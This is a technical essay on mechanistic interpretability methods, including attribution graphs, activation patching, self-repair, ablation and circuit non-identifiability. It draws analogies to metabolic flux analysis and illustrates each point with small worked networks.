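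Venkatesh and colleagues therefore define information flow using combinations of signals. A connection carries information about M if its signal helps to predict M once we know some (possibly empty) set of the other signals at that moment. Both signals in the table meet this definition. Oddly, Z carries information about M even though its sender never received the message. They conclude that this kind of flow has no "law of conservation".

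They do prove a weaker result, that all the signals at one time, taken together, cannot contain more information about the message M than all the signals at the previous time. They also prove that if an output depends on the message, an unbroken path of information flow connects the input to that output. A network can therefore copy, combine or lose information about its input, but cannot create it.

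A small network shows what this means for attribution graphs. Let p be signal 1 and q be signal 2, and let

f₁ = max(0, p + q)

f₂ = max(0, p + q − 1)

output = f₁ − 2·f₂

The output is p xor q, which is M. When M = 1 and Z = 0, p is 1 and q is 0. The graph has an edge of 1 from p to f₁ and another from f₁ to the output. f₂ is inactive, and q has no outgoing edge because its activation is zero. All the sums balance, and p appears to have carried the whole message. When M = 1 and Z = 1, the graph is the same except that q takes the place of p. Neither graph shows that the answer depends on comparing the two signals.

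Activation patching can mislead in the same way. If M and Z are both 0 in the original run and the replacement signals come from a run in which M = 1, the result depends on Z in the second run. If that Z is 0, swapping signal 1 alone changes the output to 1, and swapping signal 2 alone does nothing. If it is 1, the results are reversed. Only swapping both signals always transfers the message.

### Conservation by rule

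Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older attribution method that does conserve a total. It starts with the score of one output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each step. In its basic form, the rule for a target t is

share of s = (contribution of s / sum of all contributions to t) × relevance of t

A node's relevance is the part of the output score passed back to it. Without the constant, the contributions to the Texas feature add up to 4.4. If the feature's relevance is 2.2, each source receives relevance equal to half its contribution: 1.5 for Dallas, 0.6 for state, −0.35 for city and 0.45 for the errors. These add up to 2.2. Every layer has the same total relevance as the output, apart from any share given to constants.

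This looks more like a flux map, but the conservation comes from the rule, not the network. As in the small multiplicative network of the previous section, there is no uniquely correct way to divide a product between its two factors, and rules that divide it differently can all conserve the total. The basic rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two contributions are 3.0 and −2.9 and the target's relevance is 6, their shares are 180 and −174. Practical versions modify the rule to limit this instability.

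Ameisen and colleagues use a similar method to decide which parts of a graph to keep. They replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so they add up to 1. In the Texas example, Dallas has 52% of the influence and the error nodes have 16%. This is a reasonable way to rank nodes, but it gives "city" a positive 12% even though "city" lowered the feature's input.

Relevance propagation is useful even if its totals have no physical meaning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a tool that uses relevance propagation to help read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their preliminary tests, the tool found intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, one of which did not use relevance propagation. The J++ lens includes other improvements, so the comparison does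 not isolate the effect of the propagation rule.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

Attribution graphs have become easier to make and more widely used. The free library from Hanna and colleagues handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the graphs to a model that processes images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to an image generator by training transcoders for all 32 of its MLP blocks. Researchers are also working on the attention gap. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a small independent project on GPT-2, trains transcoders for the queries and keys that determine where attention goes.

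Each graph still covers a single prompt, whereas biochemists can use one reaction network for many experiments. The direct weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could provide such a network. But features that are never active together can have large weights between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these misleading connections in a one-layer transformer.

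Recent work also casts doubt on the features themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that about half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. Using only the most active neurons, with a simple learned correction, left the model's predictions closer to the original's than using transcoders did. Transcoders were better at representing specific two-word phrases and at reconstructing the MLP output. But if a feature disappears when researchers retrain the transcoder, its edges are weak evidence about the original network.

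Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits instead of learned replacements. Shabalin and Piotrowski found partial support for this hypothesis, but they also found that neurons often have several meanings at lower activation levels.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

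Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less, and the team needs to investigate real cases of unwanted behaviour. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into ordinary language is showing more promise. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. The tools can suggest what a model is representing at some point, which investigators often want to know, but they do not measure how much each path contributed to an answer.

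## Whether an intervention disturbs the computation it traces

Carbon-13 hardly disturbs the reactions it traces, whereas deuterium slows some of the reactions it traces. An intervention on a neural network must change the computation to have a measurable effect. The result is still useful if two conditions hold, though either can fail: the network processes the new activation with the components it uses on ordinary inputs, and the other components keep working as they normally do.

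### Activations that no input produces

Ordinary inputs produce only some of the possible activations. Suppose they always keep two numbers in a layer, taken as a point, within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Ordinary inputs can produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce points that ordinary inputs don't, unless the points from ordinary inputs fill a box with sides parallel to the axes.

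They also examined three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations from a small set of learned features, and swapping activations along trained directions. All three moved activations measurably away from natural ones. Some experiments make larger changes; Grant and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

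An unnatural activation is sometimes harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing. It is a problem when it activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network in which four numbers feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

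u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Inputs of type A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of type B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the types is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B activation changes the answer to A:

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
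| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the first B activation, the whole effect comes from u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this and conclude that this direction carries the distinction between A and B. Averages can be unnatural too. The average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network's answer for it is B.

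Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. In a larger version of this network, a context signal can produce a third answer, C. Normally, no signal below 1 produces C, but after the intervention, any signal above 0.75 does. An experiment that used only weaker signals would not reveal this.

Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for swaps along trained directions. During training, they penalise the distance between each altered activation and the average of natural activations that should have the same meaning. On an artificial task, this cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps still gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. However, an altered activation can be close to the natural ones and still trigger a hidden route.

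### A patch through a dormant route

In 2023, researchers described a related problem with swapping an activation along a single direction. It can be illustrated with a network that computes three numbers from its input x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output does not depend on h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so h₃ alone determines the output. An input of 1 gives an output of 1, and an input of 3 gives 3.

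Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value from the run on 3, and keeps the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1. The sum rises from 1 to 3, so h₁ becomes 2 and h₂ becomes 1. The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3, although h₃ has not changed. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their values from the run on 3 would not change the output, because h₂ is zero in both runs.

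Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this pattern in a language model completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching one direction in an MLP layer changed the predicted name, but patching the whole layer did not. They argued that researchers need further evidence before saying that a direction represents something, though they did not reject the method.

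Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covered explanations that most researchers would want to accept. They attributed the practical examples to how the directions had been trained and tested. Geiger then became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Both sides agree that such patches can change the output, but they disagree about when this makes an explanation wrong, and the question was still contested in late 2026. Patching the whole layer is an easy extra test, but a null result does not prove that the direction is misleading, because other changes in the layer could cancel its effect.

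### The right output by the wrong route

With image classifiers, a test can give a good score even when the computation it measures is far from the original. To test a ranking of an image's pixels by supposed importance, researchers often start with a blank image and add the pixels in that order. The ranking gets a high insertion score if the classifier quickly returns to its original answer.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, trained rankings directly to maximise this score. They then tested whether the score depended on the classifier's original computation. For each of 3,000 images, they switched off internal channels one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered most to the original answer, until its probability had fallen by half. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated how much of the score survived:

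| Ranking | Score, VGG16 | Share surviving | Score, ResNet50 | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight established methods | 0.43–0.49 | 36–42% | 0.48–0.57 | 38–46% |
| Trained for the score | 0.73 | 79% | 0.85 | 82% |
| Trained with a constraint | 0.51 | 36% | 0.59 | 42% |

The rankings trained only for the score did best on the usual measure, but most of that score did not depend on the channels that produced the original answer. The same kind of optimisation could make the classifiers identify a requested object in an all-black image, for about 95% of targets on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet50.

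The constraint in the last row blocks any training step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. It reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1%. The insertion scores also fell but stayed slightly above those of the established methods.

These results come from deliberate optimisation, so they do not show that ordinary patching reroutes computation this often. They are more relevant to methods that search for an intervention with a large effect, such as training a direction to swap. Switching channels off can also create unnatural activations, which weakens the test. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that removed parts of the image gave 45% for the unconstrained ranking and 46 to 47% for two established methods, so it did not distinguish the ranking from those methods.

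### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can also change what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the score of the model's original answer. In their examples, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

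Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour, called self-repair, when they removed single attention heads from models of several sizes and families. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely across tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

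They estimated that perhaps 30% of self-repair came from normalisation, the step in which the network divides its final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor increases the remaining contributions by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

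A small effect from removing a component can have two quite different explanations. In the first, a component contributes a, and a later one always subtracts 70% of it:

y = a − 0.7a

If a = 1, then y = 0.3. Removing the first component takes away its contribution of 1 but also stops the second component from subtracting 0.7, so y falls by only 0.3, to zero, without any other component switching on. In the second case, a spare component contributes 1 only when a is zero. Removing a then leaves the output at 1, although a had produced all of it. Setting a to 0.5 distinguishes the two cases. The first output falls halfway to zero, from 0.3 to 0.15. The second falls from 1 to 0.5, but returns to 1 when a reaches zero.

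Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used this approach on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the measured effect on the answer. The researchers varied these neurons between their value on a true statement and their value on a matching false one, and measured how much other components then contributed. They expressed each change as a dose:

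dose = (inserted value − midpoint) / (natural value − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on the true and false statements. A dose of 1 therefore leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two values, and −1 replaces the value with the one from the other statement.

The contributions of 68 of the 81 downstream components changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. For 52 of those 68, the contribution to the right answer rose as the signal weakened, which makes them counterweights like the 0.7a above. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variation at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off.

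This is good evidence that much apparent repair is ordinary computation rather than a reaction to damage. Ahmad and colleagues go further, offering ordinary computation as a single explanation of self-repair, but they tested only one task in the larger models. In GPT-2 small, an older, much smaller model, seven of the ten attention heads they could test on the task with Mary and John followed the same rule. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked in the larger models, far less than the earlier estimate of 30%, although the two experiments changed the networks differently.

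The dose formula also shows why setting a neuron to zero can be a drastic change. If the neuron's values on the two statements are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2 and zero is a dose of −2. If they are 3 and 2.5, the midpoint is 2.75 and zero is a dose of −11, which is far outside the natural range.

Compensation can hide important components from a search that removes them one at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the answer and eight that act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking the 141 heads other than those three would find the backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised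 the figure to 94%.

Self-repair may become less effective as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They removed enough attention heads to reduce the score difference between the two names by 0.5 before any self-repair. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the full loss and ended about 0.05 above its original score difference. The largest, with 12 billion, still ended about 0.38 below its original.

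The smaller model had more suppression to release. Some of its heads normally lower the score of the name it is about to predict by about 25% of the final score difference, compared with 5% in the largest model. Compensation still occurred in the largest model. In a related test, preventing selected backup heads from responding increased the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. Removing a component is therefore a less misleading test in the larger Pythia models, at least on this task, but it still does not measure the component's direct contribution.

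### Small changes and gradients

A very small change to an activation avoids many of these problems because the activation stays close to its natural value. The gradient is the change in output per unit of change in the activation, for an infinitely small change. Researchers can calculate it without altering the network.

But a gradient describes only the network's current state. For y = a·b, the gradient with respect to a is b, so raising a by 0.01 raises y by 0.02 when b is 2 and by 0.06 when b is 6. When b is zero, a appears to have no effect, even though it would have one at any other value of b.

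Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of full-sized swaps:

estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) × gradient

For vectors, we apply this to each number and add the results. One run on each input and one backward calculation give estimates for every component, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each swap.

In the earlier multiplicative network, a = 1 and b = 2, and their replacement values are 3 and 6. The estimates for the separate swaps are 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 1 = 4. Both are exact, but their sum is half the joint effect of 16.

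Even the estimate for a single swap can be wrong when the network has a threshold or a limit. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a − 2) and a rises from 1 to 5. The unit's output rises from 0 to 3, but its gradient at a = 1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect.

Attention causes a similar problem. If a head gives 99% of its attention to one of two positions, the gradient of that share with respect to the score difference is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. A swap that lowers the score difference by 10 moves almost all the attention to the other position, but attribution patching predicts a shift of only about 10 percentage points. Attribution patching is useful for finding components to test, but a low estimate is weak evidence that a component does not matter.

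*Transformer Field Theory* compared gradient estimates with measured effects in GPT-2 models. In one test on GPT-2 small, the researchers took the difference between the activations for prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", and added varying amounts of it to the first prompt's activation. Across 20 pairs of countries, the estimates were close to the measured effects. This was a relatively easy test because they made the change near the end of the network, where little nonlinear processing remained. At other locations, some measured effects differed greatly from the estimates.

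### Reconstruction as an inverse problem

*Transformer Field Theory* also proposes working backwards from a desired change to the intervention that would cause it. For small changes, the relation is

change in later activations = G × change inserted earlier

G is a matrix of gradients that describes how a change at each layer and token affects every later one. The task is to find the inserted change from the left-hand side. This resembles the inverse problem in flux analysis, where G takes the place of the forward calculation from fluxes to labels.

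G is far too large to calculate in full. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector, G would have about 34 billion entries, so the researchers measured only parts of it. They tested the forward calculation but only proposed solving the inverse problem.

A solution would also need extra assumptions. If the output's gradients with respect to two activations are 2 and 1, the changes (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2) all raise the output by 4. The proposal would use rules to choose among them, such as preferring changes to few locations. The chosen intervention can produce the behaviour, but the network may have originally produced it in a different way.

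### Varying the size and source of a change

One check is to repeat an intervention at several sizes. In the example with a·b, moving both values halfway to their replacements gives 2 × 4 = 8, an increase of 6. Moving them all the way gives an increase of 16, more than twice as much, so the effect is not linear. But a straight line doesn't show that a component acts independently of the others, because changing a alone gives a straight line whose slope depends on b.

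*Transformer Field Theory* tested whether reinserting a change measured at a middle layer could reproduce its later effects. The error was lowest for changes of intermediate size. Larger changes were too nonlinear, and the smallest were hard to measure reliably.

Varying the size of the intervention also doesn't always expose a hidden route. In the three-unit network, adding the average difference to the first B activation has no effect until two-thirds of it has been added. Moving the same activation towards the first A activation, which uses the normal route through u₁, also has no effect until two-thirds of the way, so the threshold alone doesn't identify which unit is responsible.

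A second check is to compare the effects of an artificial value with those of a value taken from a real input. Comparing final answers is again not enough, because both interventions produce A. The later activations differ, because the natural value activates u₁ and the artificial one activates u₃. Zhang and Nanda did this kind of check in language models when they compared noise with a real replacement subject, and the two gave different results.

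When the two disagree, the value from a real input is usually better evidence about normal processing. It can still form an unnatural combination with the activations around it, as when a swap between (1, 0) and (0, 1) produced (1, 1). Researchers can check for this by comparing the later activations with those from ordinary runs and by repeating the swap in several contexts.

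## Why several paths can fit the same evidence

Even when an intervention keeps the activations natural, several explanations may predict its result equally well. The network may have more than one route to the same output, or researchers may be able to describe the same activations in more than one way.

### Two routes that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. (The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study, in which a standard analysis found activity in a dead salmon that seemed to track the emotions in photographs.) A network receives a bit X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is

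Y = A or B

which is 1 if at least one copy is 1. Y therefore always equals X.

Researchers often test a proposed circuit for faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. Suppose ablating a component here sets it to 0. A circuit with only A passes, because Y then equals A, which equals X. A circuit with only B also passes, as does one with both. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the circuit with both, which is the only complete description, and leaves the other two tied. Since A and B are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

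Setting B to 1 while X is 0 breaks the tie. The network then outputs 1, but a circuit with only A predicts 0, because it leaves B out. If X is 0 half the time, the candidates make these shares of wrong predictions:

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

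Only the circuit with both routes is always right. The new test is an interchange intervention because it sets B to 1, the value B takes on the other input.

This network is an example of overdetermination, in which several pathways can each produce the same output alone. Overdetermination can also hide pathways from a researcher who removes one component at a time. When X is 1, the output stays at 1 if only A or only B is set to 0, so the researcher would conclude that neither matters.

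Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the usual counterfactual idea of a cause, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. By that standard, the output depends on neither A nor B, so methods that test single changes tend to miss such causes. The backup heads in GPT-2 small create a similar problem, but they respond to damage, while A and B are active all along.

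A and B have no definite shares to measure, unlike two metabolic routes, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. This remains true even after the researcher has found both.

### Identifiable relative to a task

*The Dead Salmons* defines an interpretability task by a set of weighted questions, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest average error, not counting differences the researchers decided in advance to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the task as well as the network.

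The first column of the example table is a task with one question, and three circuits tie on it. Adding the other two questions makes the task identifiable. If at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only remove candidates from the tie.

Considering fewer explanations can also leave a single best one, but it may be wrong. If a researcher considered only the first two circuits in the table, A would fit best on every set of questions. However, its average error over the three columns would be 17%, a sign that neither circuit was adequate. Similarly, a flux model that leaves out a reaction sometimes fails to fit the labels, which is a sign that the model is inadequate.

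*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this lack of a unique answer from three other problems: noisy estimates, a set of candidate explanations that contains no good one, and a measurement that does not match the claim. Any of the four can lead two research groups to disagree about the same network, but they need different remedies.

### Effects along chosen paths

Causal inference, the study of how to establish cause and effect from data, has its own theory of paths. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The boulder affects survival by two paths that cancel. It endangers the hiker directly, and it protects the hiker by making them duck.

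In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) defines the effect along a chosen set of paths. The input changes from a reference value to a new one, but only the chosen connections carry the change. Every other connection carries the value it would carry under the reference input. Path patching applies the same idea to neural networks.

In the earlier multiplicative network, raising x from 1 to 3 had an effect of 4 through each route alone but a total effect of 16. Pearl proves a relation that accounts for the gap:

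total effect = effect along one route − effect of the reverse change along the other route

Lowering x from 3 to 1 through one route alone changes the output by −12, and 4 − (−12) = 16.

In people, such effects are hard to measure. Pearl considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. Isolating the drug's direct effect would require each treated patient to take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find that amount, researchers would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. They can sometimes estimate an average effect instead, but only with further assumptions.

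For some paths, even the average effect cannot be determined. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives an example using a simplified model of AZT, an AIDS drug. In the model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics used to treat it. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received antibiotics as though they had not taken AZT. We cannot determine this effect, because pneumonia would have to reflect the presence of AZT along one path and its absence along the other. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness".

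They prove that no set of ordinary experiments can determine this effect in general. Their proof uses two models that agree on every experiment but differ in how individuals respond. Adapted to AZT, with three equally common types of patient, the models give these cases of pneumonia:

| Patient type | Without AZT | With AZT, model 1 | With AZT, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
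| 3 | No | Yes | No |

In both models, a third of untreated patients and two-thirds of treated patients get pneumonia. AZT changes every patient's outcome in model 1, but only the outcomes of type 2 patients in model 2. A trial cannot distinguish the models, because each patient's outcome is observed either with treatment or without it, not both.

This obstacle disappears in a neural network because path patching can send a component's values from two runs along different connections. The weights stay the same, so nothing corresponds to the unknown patient type. The combination of values may be unnatural, but researchers can measure its effect on the output directly.

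Other researchers have addressed the obstacle by changing the definitions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) restates questions about indirect effects so that future randomised trials could test them. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines effects through interventions on the paths themselves, so the effects are identifiable with or without a recanting witness.

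Choosing which paths to test is hard even with full access. Mueller notes that the number of paths between two components grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Keeping only the components that affect the final answer shortens the list, but it can leave out components that explain an intermediate step.

Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. The circuit included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller made that feature the target instead of the model's final answer, the same method found a chain of earlier features that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

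### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

One of the small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or of two input bits. The researchers tested every possible circuit by running each as a separate network, and 85 circuits computed exclusive-or perfectly.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so the same neuron can fit several gates. For example, if a neuron adds two input bits, its value is 0, 1 or 2. Counting anything above 0.5 as "on" makes it an OR gate, and counting only values above 1.5 makes it an AND gate. Both readings can be valid if consistent readings exist for the neurons that follow. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

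The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two of the many algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if every interchange intervention gave the predicted output, and still found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No trained network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second search. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

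These totals exaggerate how many meaningfully different explanations there are. The researchers counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that rule, the first network in this section has three incompatible circuits, although "either A or B is enough" covers them all. The circuit test also required only that the circuit give the right output on its own, and that requirement failed to separate A from B. The 159 matches are stronger evidence of a problem because they passed interchange interventions.

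The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. We can't infer from this how many explanations would fit a language model, but we also see no sign that the problem disappears with more realistic data.

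### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers cannot test every circuit in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of neurons. In an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons as units, removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary. Using smaller models, Yavuz tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each 12-neuron group.

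In the first study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the score difference between the options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This seems to suggest that the selected neurons help the model recall capitals, but the score difference hardly changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions.

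The two results are compatible because the activations were nearly constant. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only about 0.12. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model needed for all the questions, whereas resampling left that signal in place. The neurons mattered, but there was no evidence that they held information specific to one country or city.

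The second study used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The middle step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz ran three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the full question and on its first step ("Who is the main character?"). He then copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first-step run into the full-question run. This made the models rank the middle step above the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

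Most groups contained more neurons than were needed to change the preference. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original score difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test. Simple arithmetic could produce it, though. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the score difference by 1. If the difference is 3.5, any four neurons can reverse it, so the group contains three separate sets of four. If it is 6.5, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap.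 The measured effects were roughly additive, which is close enough to make this explanation plausible.

These alternatives are therefore not necessarily redundant routes. In the network with A and B, changing one route from 1 to 0 leaves the output the same, but in Yavuz's experiment, changing either of two subsets changes the output. Yavuz's result shows that several interventions can change an answer, but it doesn't show that several pathways originally produced it.

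Part of the effect also came from disruption alone. Copying activations from a two-step question with a different middle step still lowered the typical score difference by 85 to 92%. Copying them from the matching first-step question lowered it by 152 to 189%, enough to reverse the preference. All the findings about subsets also depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected. The selection favoured neurons that had an effect on their own, so it would tend to miss any that matter only in combination.

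### When analysts make different choices

Researchers must also decide how to search for a circuit, how to ablate components and how to measure success. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much these choices matter. Mahale was responding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work. If two competent analysts would file contradictory accounts of the same system, the filing has little value as evidence.

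Mahale studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using only analysis settings from published software. Of the study's 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and how many components it involved.

The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections when counted this way, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

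The measure of success was the most influential setting, but holding it fixed reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they included, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. For random circuits of matching sizes, the figure was 38.2%, so the search methods did better than chance but did not produce a stable answer.

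Non-identifiability requires several explanations to fit equally well, so it cannot account for all of this disagreement. Many of these circuits fitted badly. Average accuracy was about 51% for the smallest circuits and 95% for the largest, and guessing between two names would give 50%. The circuits also tended to succeed on different sentences, so they were not interchangeable explanations of the same behaviour. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.015.

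The analysts in this design also asked different questions. One measure of success tests whether the circuit can produce the answer alone, and another tests whether the rest of the network fails without it. In the A-or-B network, A passes the first test but fails the second. Some of the 73.2% therefore reflects different tasks, in the sense used in *The Dead Salmons*, and analysts could reduce it by stating which task they mean. The study covers one model and one behaviour, so the percentages may be quite different for others.

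### Different units for the same activations

Researchers can tell redundant routes in a neural network apart if they find the right intervention, just as biochemists can separate two metabolic routes with a better tracer. Finding that intervention may be hard in a large network, where different routes may matter for different inputs. But because researchers have full access to the activations, they are better placed than biochemists studying *Corynebacterium glutamicum*, who could not determine all five rates from any steady-state labelling data.

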